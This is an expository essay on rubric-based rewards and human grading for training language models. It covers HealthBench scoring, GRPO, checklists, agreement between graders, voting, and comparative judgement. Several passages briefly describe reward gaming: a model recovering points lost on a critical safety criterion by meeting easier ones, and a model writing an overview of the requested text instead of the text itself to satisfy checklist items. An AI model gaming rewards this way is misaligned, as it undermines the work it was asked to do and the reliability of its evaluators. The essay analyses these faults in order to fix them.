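Training slightly encourages the reply with the invented dose under the lower penalty, but under the higher penalty discourages it as strongly as the useless reply. GRPO adjusts the probability of the whole reply, so the higher penalty also makes the correct emergency advice in it less likely, and training has to offset this by reinforcing the same advice in the faultless reply.

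### HealthBench's version of the formula

HealthBench keeps penalties as negative numbers and divides by the positive points only. With a penalty of 4, the reply with the invented dose gets (10 − 4)/10, or 0.6, and the reply without the emergency action gets 0.5. A blank reply gets 0, whereas the formula above would give it 4/14 for not inventing anything. Both formulas still produce the same GRPO advantages, because within one rubric HealthBench's scores are the other formula's scores multiplied by a constant and shifted by another. GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group's mean and the multiplier when it divides by the standard deviation.

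That is no longer true if someone rounds negative scores up to zero. In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician has a hemophilia patient whose bleeding won't stop and whose blood pressure is dropping. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first two sentences, subtracts 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help, and gives 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The company's assistant mentioned fluids but met no other requirement, so it scored (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12. The missing call for help counted twice and lowered the score by 20 points, in a rubric with only 25 to earn. The physicians may have intended that, but an author who checks the criteria one at a time could easily do it by accident.

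Ravichandran's team raises this −0.12 to zero. Inspect Evals leaves individual scores negative and limits only the average over all conversations. The difference is usually modest in a test, but it matters more in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes limiting each reply's score to between 0 and 1 as the standard choice in training. A reply at −0.12 and a far more dangerous one at −0.6 then both get zero, so GRPO can't favor the less dangerous reply.

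The wording of a penalty also has to match its sign. Gunjal and colleagues print two sample rubrics, and the wording and sign match in only one of them. In the medical rubric, the penalty item is "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection, with a weight of −1, so a reply loses a point for the omission. In the chemistry rubric, the item is that the answer must not make a certain mistake, also with a weight of −1, so a reply that avoids the mistake would lose a point. In their weighted-sum training, they replaced these numbers with positive weights, which fixes the chemistry item but makes the medical one reward replies for leaving out the risks.

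### What a HealthBench score means

Two careful physicians often mark the same criterion differently. Agnoli and colleagues checked 3,000 randomly chosen physician-graded examples from HealthBench using macro-F1, a measure on which perfect agreement scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, acting as the AI judge, scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. The judge therefore agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but neither level of agreement was high. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria. Their disagreements didn't cancel out within a case, so their total scores for the same reply differed by 0.235 on average.

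A low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad answer, either. In OpenAI's original study, as reported by Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13, those who could consult replies from April 2025 models scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49. The physicians working without AI probably scored low because they wrote short replies and the rubrics give a large share of their points for completeness.

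HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench with 525 cases from clinicians' own conversations, adjusts scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Physicians scored 0.437 on it and GPT-5.4 scored 0.481 (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, *MDIA*, 2026). Its tasks differ from those in the original HealthBench, so the length adjustment may explain only part of the physicians' improvement.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who develop a medical AI system, also found that a common testing program can produce misleading scores. In 115 of the 525 cases the clinician asks a follow-up question, but the program passes only the last message to the model, even though the rubric covers the whole conversation. When they passed on the full conversation, their unchanged system's score rose from 0.61 to 0.66.

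A total can also hide different kinds of failure. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, Google's summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where a physician had anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it, a figure that would matter much more to a patient than the total.

### Choosing the weights

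In HealthBench, the people who wrote the criteria also set the points. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), developers can also learn weights from preference data, derive them from correlations among the criteria, or adjust them during training.

On average, the choice seems to matter less than the chest-pain example suggests. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on a method for training AI agents to behave safely, compares weights that an AI set for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. All three models scored higher on safety with the fixed weights, by 0.1 to 3.0 points. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%.

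This makes sense, because changing positive weights can reorder two replies only if each is better on some criterion. But those cases include replies that make up for a dangerous omission with several minor virtues, and an average over thousands of prompts gives little information about them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this as a basic weakness of the weighted sum, since a model can learn to recover the points lost on a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones.

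One remedy is the gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which gives a reply zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them, however well it does on the rest. If the emergency action were essential in the chest-pain rubric, the reply that lacked it would score zero with either penalty.

The drawback of a gate is that the model learns nothing from a group of replies that all fail it. If each reply has a 10% chance of meeting the essential criterion, all eight replies in a group will fail 43% of the time. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) make this calculation for pass-or-fail rewards in general in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a small model to rewrite search queries at the investment company Vanguard. With a pass-or-fail reward, replies differed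 in score in only 6.5% of groups, compared with 44% when they added graded criteria. A gate is therefore safer for a model that usually meets the essential criteria than for one that is still learning to meet them.

Weighted sums also treat the criteria as independent, though they often aren't. A reply that names the wrong tablet might still earn the points for explaining perfectly how to take it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a graph of which criteria depend on which, so that a judge's doubts about one criterion can lower the credit for another.

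### Does training on rubrics work?

*Rubrics as Rewards*, the 2025 study by Gunjal and colleagues, gives the clearest comparison of rubrics with simpler grading. For this experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, an AI judge graded them, and GRPO did the rest. Only the way the judge graded changed:

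| What the AI judge used to rate a reply from 1 to 10 | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the prompt and the reply | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training the model to imitate expert answers, with no grading at all, gave 20.4%.

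A judge giving a plain rating has to work out what matters in each reply. Providing a reference answer raised the result by 7.8 points, and providing an AI-written rubric raised it by about as much, 8.1 points. Using both added 12.0 points, less than the sum of the two gains, presumably because they give the judge some of the same information about what a good reply contains.

The smaller gaps in the table are less certain. Inspect Evals reports standard errors of about 2 points on 250 HealthBench conversations, which implies about 1 point on 1,000. The result therefore doesn't show that AI writes better rubrics than physicians do. Still, the physicians' rubrics gave no visible advantage, which is surprising because the same group of physicians wrote the rubrics used in the test.

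The benefit also depended on the judge. In a separate comparison, adding a rubric raised the result by 4.7 points with the smallest of four judges, but by only 0.1 points with a judge twice its size.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four criteria for every prompt: correct, complete, concise and useful. This did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. For the iron tablets, the criterion "fully answers all essential parts of the question" doesn't list the warning signs as essential, so the judge has to supply that knowledge itself, as it would for a plain rating. Broad criteria also separate replies poorly, because most of a group may pass all four, which leaves little difference in scores for GRPO to use.

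Generic criteria can work when the requests are all alike. Bansal and colleagues used the same four criteria for every query, including whether the rewrite kept the user's intent and the names in the question. They tailored these criteria to the task by deriving them from experts' explanations of about 100 graded examples.

### One overall rating or a weighted sum

In all three rubric rows of the table, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. In their alternative, explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and the weighted sum gives the score. The weights are fixed at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In their main experiments, the overall rating gave the best results.

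The researchers suggest that fixed weights are brittle. Every important criterion gets the same weight of 0.7, whether it concerns a drug interaction or the order of a calculation. A judge giving an overall rating can decide that failing to advise calling an ambulance ruins the whole reply, ignore a criterion that doesn't fit, or give credit for strengths the rubric's writer didn't expect. They didn't test which of these explains the difference.

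A strange score is harder to diagnose when the judge gives only an overall rating. If the judge marks each criterion separately, a developer can find the one that produced the score and rewrite it. A single rating out of 10 doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria or whether it used them at all. Gunjal and colleagues leave the choice between the two methods to the developer.

### Checklists

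A closely related method uses no numbers from experts. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) turned 130,000 real user requests into checklists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains three commas.

The researchers got better checklists by basing them on ways an answer could fail than by asking an AI to break the request into parts. They had four small models of different sizes answer the request, then asked a larger model to list all the ways such answers could fail and rate the importance of each from 0 to 100. When they compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 requests, they preferred the ones made from failures 56% of the time and the ones made directly from the request 38% of the time. The largest difference was that more items in the failure-based checklists tested only one thing.

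An AI judge then scored two replies from 0 to 100 on each item, 25 times per item, and the researchers averaged the scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item exactly, as with the commas, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the model to prefer the reply with the higher weighted average. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without running GRPO.

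On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the trained model satisfied 84.1% of requirements, up from 78.1%. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the figure to 76.1%, so the gain came from the checklist and not just from the larger model's judgments. The study's title is too strong, because a conventional reward model reached 83.5% on the same test, and another did much better than checklists on the general requests in AlpacaEval. But checklists were the only method that improved scores on all five tests the researchers used.

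In early runs, even with a complete checklist, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself, since an overview can satisfy many items. The researchers fixed this by adding a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the reply to address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone. A rubric for a single prompt may therefore still need a few general criteria for faults its author would think too obvious to mention.

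### Who should write the rubric, and how long should it be?

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, AI-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' and cost almost nothing, but the best of them depended on reference answers. Without reference answers, rubrics by six different models gave results between 31.1% and 34.2%, and the model's size made little difference. Seeing a reference answer raised the result for OpenAI's o3-mini by 3.5 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the six models. On this evidence, a developer with a limited budget should have experts write good reference answers and let AI write the criteria.

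This advice may not hold outside medicine and science. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that reference answers in those fields are unusually clear-cut, whereas lawyers may dispute the reference answer. Criteria and reference answers written by an AI can also favor that AI. Wang and colleagues criticize DeepResearch-Bench, a test of research reports, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored more than 97% of the possible marks, far ahead of other models.

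Gunjal's rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. Keeping only the essential ones lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the minor criteria helped. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. The researchers think an AI has difficulty predicting which mistakes a model will make. The confusion over signs may also have contributed.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) settled on 30 criteria for each case in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical test. In a pilot, most cases needed between 28 and 32. Shorter rubrics missed core content, and longer ones spread the marks over minor details. They gave every criterion the same weight and acknowledge that this ignores how serious an error is. They also asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians mark the answers. The average answer met only 10 of the 30 criteria.

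Zheng and colleagues take this as the minimum for a useful answer and give credit only from the tenth criterion on. That prevents a model from earning credit for a few scattered facts. But the minimum also shows that a long rubric covers far more than a competent doctor would write, so a model trained on one will learn to write more than a doctor would.

### What a gradable task leaves out

Strict criteria are easier to mark, but they can also change the task. Pareto, which supplies training data to AI developers, argues in *90% of human expertise is not verifiable* that this is common in the industry. It says that clients approve only tasks that fit rigid criteria, so task writers restructure their prompts until the answers are easy to score. According to Pareto, this removes the decisions that needed an expert and rules out correct but unconventional approaches. It describes dozens of projects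 that were supposed to test expert reasoning but in practice tested whether a model could follow instructions. Pareto has an interest in selling more careful work, and its 90% is a rough average from its own projects, but the process it describes is plausible.

In the baker's loan example, the question is whether the bank should lend, and an experienced lender first has to decide what that depends on. A developer who wants consistent grades might instead ask the model to compare expected profit with the loan repayments, say whether the ratio exceeds 1.25 and list three risks. Anyone could grade the answer, but the prompt already specifies the ratio, the threshold and the number of risks. A model could therefore miss that the lease on the new shop ends before the loan does and still get full marks.

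Developers can avoid some of this by leaving the prompt open and putting the detail in the rubric, which the model isn't given. In one HealthBench conversation, a user demands a definite cause for a headache and refuses to say anything more about it. The criteria reward a reply that expresses uncertainty and recommends professional advice. The model has to avoid naming a cause without being instructed to.

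A hidden rubric can also be too narrow. One of Gunjal's sample questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood. The reference answer recommends about 150 units in the first four hours, and an essential criterion requires that figure. A doctor who argued well for a different cautious dose would fail that criterion. The AI that wrote the rubric treated one expert's decision as a fact because it had only one answer to work from.

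Yang and colleagues tested how much expert-written rubrics miss in law. They took 30 tasks from an existing collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality, with instructions that varied features such as depth, nuance and willingness to take a position. Then 51 practicing lawyers either scored answers with the collection's rubrics or read two answers and chose the better one. When choosing between two answers, the lawyers picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores favored it 54.2% of the time, barely above chance. Choosing also took less time, 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for scoring with a rubric. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so most criteria didn't separate the better answer from the worse one.

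This supports the complaint less strongly than it appears to, because the better answers also tended to be longer. Yang's team reversed which answer was longer in 300 more pairs, had lawyers judge them, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, removing it would leave the lawyers at about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. Some of the length may reflect real quality, since careful legal work covers more exceptions. The rubrics clearly missed most of the intended differences, but the lawyers may have been rewarding thoroughness, or simply length, more than the judgment that Pareto says is missing.

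## Getting consistent grades from people

A developer needs to know how far to trust people's grades, whether the graders score answers with a rubric or choose between two answers, as Yang's lawyers did. The usual check is to give several people the same answers and see how often they agree. The check matters even if an AI judge will do most of the grading, because developers test AI judges against people's grades.

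### How a grading team works

OpenAI described its methods in detail in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper about training models to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions for others. They then hired graders through a freelancing site and two labeling companies, and paid them to practice, giving feedback on some of their choices. The researchers kept graders who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

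For each pair, a grader first wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean, without having seen the post. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the original. The grader then recorded which summary they preferred, and how confidently, on a 9-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each person's work came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare graders. Most batches also compared one model's summaries with human-written ones. If the graders' preference between those two had shifted over time, the researchers would have known that the team's standards were changing.

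Even so, two graders chose the same summary only 72% of the time, when chance alone would produce 50% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In the cases they discussed, their agreement rose to about 95%, so much of the disagreement probably came from one reader noticing something the other had missed. But people also give way to each other in a discussion, so the 95% may overstate how much they agreed.

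OpenAI usually collected only one judgment per comparison because it preferred having more comparisons to having more reliable ones. The reward model got worse when OpenAI left out the judgments that graders felt less sure of, and leaving out the graders with the poorest agreement didn't help. Random mistakes partly cancel out over the thousands of comparisons used in training, but they cancel out less in a test with a few hundred answers.

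### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items that two graders mark the same way. It can look impressive simply because most answers pass. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 criteria, and each marks 80 of them as met:

| | Second grader: met | Second grader: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader: met** | 70 | 10 |
| **First grader: not met** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But if each had marked 80 criteria as met at random, both would have chosen "met" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "not met" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would therefore give 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance the graders covered:

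$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each grader had marked only 50 criteria as met, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

The table also shows why the low kappa matters. Each grader found 20 failures, but they agreed on only 10. If a developer used one grader's list to fix a model, half of the items on it would be ones the other grader had accepted.

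A similar problem appears in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists assessed individual points from peer reviews. Two scientists agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a human reviewer's point was correct, but their kappa was only 0.12. If both rejected the same number of points, each rejected about 10%, and the second scientist rejected only about a fifth of the points that the first did.

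Kappa is uninformative when the sample contains almost no failures. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of graders gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure, but kappa was −0.01 because nearly every conversation got full marks. We can learn little about the graders from this result, and including more bad answers in the sample would fix that. Publishing the whole table of scores is best, since neither raw agreement nor kappa shows which mistakes the graders made.

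The studies below also use two related measures. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of graders. The intraclass correlation, used for ratings on a scale, estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but two statisticians proposed those labels in 1977 as their personal opinion.

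### How much people agree about AI answers

In early preference data, people agreed with one another about three quarters of the time. The contractors who trained OpenAI's models for Ouyang and colleagues agreed 72.6% of the time, and the new contractors who checked the results agreed 77.3%. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports 81% agreement among people comparing chatbot answers, or 63% when ties count. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found 83% raw agreement in human judgments from the same test, but a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.48.

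Experts with specific criteria grade more consistently. Three financial analysts marked 4,052 rubric items for *FinResearchBench II* (2026) with 81% raw agreement and an average kappa of 0.62. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judging whether AI answers were correct agreed 80% to 89% of the time, with kappas between 0.56 and 0.66. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), graders using a detailed rubric gave scores that correlated at 0.986. That correlation isn't comparable with a kappa, because it would stay high even if one grader were always harsher than another. When these graders disagreed with the lead expert, it was mostly about whether a financial model would be easy to check and maintain, and rarely about numbers.

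Agreement tends to fall when the question is broader. In *ICBCBench* (2026), finance experts agreed 71% of the time on which of two long reports was better. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) had six legal experts judge whether AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. Their alpha was 0.65, which the paper describes as too low for strong conclusions. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), therapy experts chose which therapeutic principle suited a case, and agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

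Experts can still disagree after practice. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports kappas between 0.45 and 0.64 for experts who rated conflict resolution and project management, even after several rounds of calibration. Agreement can also depend on which quality the experts are rating. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from AI. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, but 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user.

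### Mistakes and real disagreements

Careless mistakes and real disagreements need different remedies, so developers have to tell them apart.

One way to detect careless graders is to plant answers that no attentive person would accept. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply to a different request. The workers rated it below the proper reply more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. They still agreed with each other less about factual errors than about refusals, which are much easier to spot.

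Taste and vague requests cause many of the remaining disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two large sets of preference data in which several people had judged each pair of answers. People disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one set and 24% in the other. Style, complexity or an underspecified request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. For example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one reply had 356 words and the other 53. Factual errors and similar faults played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in one set and 24% in the other.

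In medicine, the cause of disagreement is harder to find. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the physicians who graded HealthBench answers disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Developers can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by giving graders more complete cases, but missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation.

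Differences between physicians and between criteria left 82% of the variation unexplained. Some of the rest must come from slips and some from considered opinion, but the data can't separate them because no physician graded the same case twice. Having physicians grade the same cases again a month later would help. A physician who gives a different mark was probably unsure or careless, while one who gives the same mark and can defend it probably disagrees with the other physicians.

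### When experts want different things

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers about mental health on eight qualities, from 1 to 5, after a 90-minute calibration session, and interviewed them about their reasons. Their intraclass correlations, which measure agreement between raters, were between 0.09 and 0.30, where below 0.40 usually counts as poor. They disagreed slightly more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention disorders, and the difference was statistically significant.

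The lowest figure was for how well a reply made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In the interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted every reply to state that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

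Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement comes from incompatible clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't remove it. They seem right about the philosophies, but the grades could still become more consistent. A rubric could contain one criterion for stating that the reply comes from an AI and another for recommending professional help. Both psychiatrists would probably mark these the same way. They would then disagree about how much each criterion should count, which a developer has to decide openly when setting the weights.

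The low correlations also leave room for some agreement among the psychiatrists. All the answers came from four AI models, and if most were about equally good, the psychiatrists had little real difference in quality to detect.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) usefully separates criteria that have a definite answer from those on which experts can reasonably disagree. Graders who disagree about whether a medical note keeps an instruction to seek emergency care should look again and settle on an answer. Clinicians can have good reasons to disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and a developer should keep a record of that disagreement.

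### What a majority vote removes

Developers often combine several grades by majority vote. Suppose 70% of possible graders prefer the long answer about necklaces and 30% prefer the short one. With one grader per pair, about 70% of the records for such requests will favor the long answer. That share rises to 78% with a majority vote of three graders, 84% with five, and 98% with 25.

Voting is a good way to remove graders' mistakes. In OpenAI's summary project, taking the most common choice of three graders raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But if the 30% chose differently because they like short answers, voting removes their preference from the data, and hiring more graders removes it more thoroughly.

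Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained in the standard way favored one of two answers about as strongly when graders had split as when they had agreed. Training on every individual vote didn't solve this. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at recognizing the pairs that had split graders.

The stakes are higher when the vote concerns safety. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered certain kinds of content unsafe even though the majority had labeled them safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn about those objections. Averages have a similar problem. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 and another gives a 2, the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

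Still, a lone dissenter may just have misread the text. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges that three graders per post are too few to tell a misreading from a real disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labeling, describes a shift toward keeping the whole distribution of votes. Once a developer has collected the votes, keeping them all requires no more grading and lets the developer decide later how to combine them.

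### What sways graders besides quality

Graders can also agree for bad reasons. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then had crowdworkers mark the errors. The researchers also checked 300 answers carefully themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in the assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious answers.

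Other workers rated the answers' overall quality, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. This is weaker evidence than the missed errors, because better answers may sound more confident. In a related experiment, factual errors lowered overall ratings far less than refusals did. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several later studies in which confident wording raised people's trust even in wrong answers. Its own experiment randomly varied only the tone, for instance by replacing "might" with "definitely", so differences in length couldn't explain the result.

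Evidence that human graders favor long answers is mixed. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese preference data, found that people favored the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. Sensible readers would do the same if they wanted a complete answer without padding.

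*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the largest recent study, used 137,000 votes from a French government website where people compare two anonymous models. It accounted for which models had written the answers and for several features of style at once. A typical difference in the use of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and a typical difference in varied vocabulary with 17% higher odds. These effects are small, turning an even chance into about 53% and 54%. But adjusting for all the style features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

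Zilinskas and colleagues don't claim that the adjusted ranking is better, because it didn't match independent tests of ability more closely. Bold text can make an answer easier to use, and varied vocabulary may reflect better writing. An experiment that changes only the formatting could help separate its effect from that of better writing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes one in which two people compared formatted and plain versions of 30 answers. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, which could easily be chance with only 60 choices.

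*compar:IA* (2026) lists other possible influences on votes. Users may favor the model that replies faster, and some may vote without reading both answers carefully.

### Who the graders are

Of the 21 graders who answered a demographic survey in OpenAI's summary project, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and none was over 60. Whether this mix matters depends on what the graders are asked to do.

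*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for graders: they can extend the developers' own judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide on behalf of a wider public. OpenAI's summary graders had the first role, since OpenAI chose which ones to keep by how well they agreed with its researchers. Physicians who check a dose of iron provide evidence, so their training matters more than their nationality. But graders who decide how a model should discuss religion or politics are acting for millions of users, and it is hard to see what would entitle a few dozen contractors to do that.

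A narrow pool of graders may already have influenced models' opinions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which models' opinions matched those of liberal, educated, Western people more closely than those of other groups. The text that models learn from before any grading could also explain this.

### A century of marking essays

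Teachers had these problems long before AI developers did. In 1912 the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott had more than a hundred schools mark the same two English papers on a 100-point scale. The marks for one paper ran from about 50 to the high 90s. Critics replied that English was subjective, so Starch and Elliott repeated the study with a geometry paper, and the marks varied even more.

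That same year, Milo Hillegas published a scale for marking English compositions. It was a series of sample compositions in order of quality, and a teacher looked for the sample closest in quality to the pupil's work. *Exploring AI with rubrics* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) describes the scale as an attempt at consistency where no single answer is correct.

In 1961 Paul Diederich and two colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization, asked 53 readers from several professions to sort 300 student essays into nine grades, without giving them any criteria. More than 90% of the essays received at least seven different grades. The researchers analyzed which readers agreed with each other and found five groups, which differed in how much they cared about ideas, organization, wording, mechanics and personal style. Much of the disagreement therefore came from real differences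 in what the readers valued. Diederich later promoted marking each quality separately, which makes every reader consider all of them and lets an examiner decide how much each one counts.

Scoring each quality separately works only if graders can judge it independently of the others. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), people who scored machine translations on several qualities gave scores that rose and fell together. The crowdworkers in Hosking's study marked replies to the wrong request as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91. Graders who give eight scores can therefore be making far fewer than eight independent judgments.

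The Australian education researcher Royce Sadler objected to preset criteria altogether in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009). Sadler noted that experienced markers sometimes find a piece of work mediocre although it meets every criterion, or excellent although it doesn't. Sadler argued that adding criteria can't fix this, because nobody can list in advance every quality that might matter, and some become relevant only when a marker reads a particular piece. A eulogy might get every name right and still be dull, and the best one might succeed by teasing the dead man. Sadler therefore wanted markers to judge the whole work first and then explain their verdict using whichever criteria were relevant to that work.

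This argument is strong for eulogies and much weaker for drug doses, where a short list can cover the errors that matter most. It also depends on the marker's overall impression usually being right when it conflicts with the criteria. Hosking's results cast some doubt on this, because the impression may come from a confident tone.

### Choosing between two pieces of work

Comparative judgement avoids both marks and criteria. Markers read two pieces of work and say only which is better, and an algorithm combines many such choices into a scale. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the method in 1927, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Compare the marking*. A common version, which *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) describes in use at a university, is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each piece of work a score *s* and predicts the choices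 as follows:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If two pieces have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A piece that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. The algorithm fits the scores to all the choices as closely as possible. Many reward models use the same formula.

Comparisons remove differences in strictness between markers. A harsh marker might give two essays 4 and 6 while a generous one gives them 7 and 9, but both prefer the second essay. Comparisons can also be faster. In a school trial that Tes describes, they took 20 to 30 seconds per script, about a tenth of the time of ordinary marking, and produced similar results.

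Much of the evidence for comparative judgement comes from people who promote it. No More Marking, which sells the method, reports in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that two people agree on the better piece about 85% of the time. researchED's *Comparative judgement* (2018) gives a margin of error of 2 marks on a 40-mark essay. The exam board AQA's *Comparative Judgement* says the biggest advantage is that many examiners judge each piece, so a fair test would give ordinary marking the same amount of labor. No More Marking cites a study by England's exam regulator in which comparisons matched the accuracy of double marking in half the time. On that evidence, comparisons save time but aren't inherently more accurate.

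Comparisons also have drawbacks for training AI. Grading 16 answers to one prompt with a rubric takes 16 gradings, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, though an algorithm can manage with fewer. The choices may not form a ranking, since people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An answer can also win a comparison without being good enough. If neither reply to the user whose father has chest pain mentions an ambulance, one of them still wins. The university avoided this problem by setting a grade boundary at the lowest-ranked script that met certain criteria.

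Finally, when markers only choose the better answer, they give no reasons, so nobody can tell a student or developer what to improve, or notice a bad choice. No More Marking found that when people's choices differed greatly from an AI's, the people were wrong, mostly because handwriting had swayed them. Criteria are safer for the reply about iron tablets because they reveal a missing warning even when every reply lacks it. Comparisons are probably better for eulogies, because people can recognize a good one more easily than they can define what makes it good.

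### Reliability and validity

Agreement between graders is a form of reliability, the consistency of grades. Validity means that grades measure what they are supposed to measure. If a developer told graders to score replies about iron tablets by counting the words, the graders would agree almost perfectly, with a kappa near 1, but the scores wouldn't show which replies would help a patient.

Poor reliability limits validity. In standard test theory, the correlation between a set of grades and true quality can't exceed the square root of the grades' reliability. A single psychiatrist's grades in Jafari's study had an overall reliability of 0.27, so the limit is 0.52. Averaging all three psychiatrists' grades raises the reliability to 0.53 and the limit to 0.72, assuming there is a single true quality for them to find.

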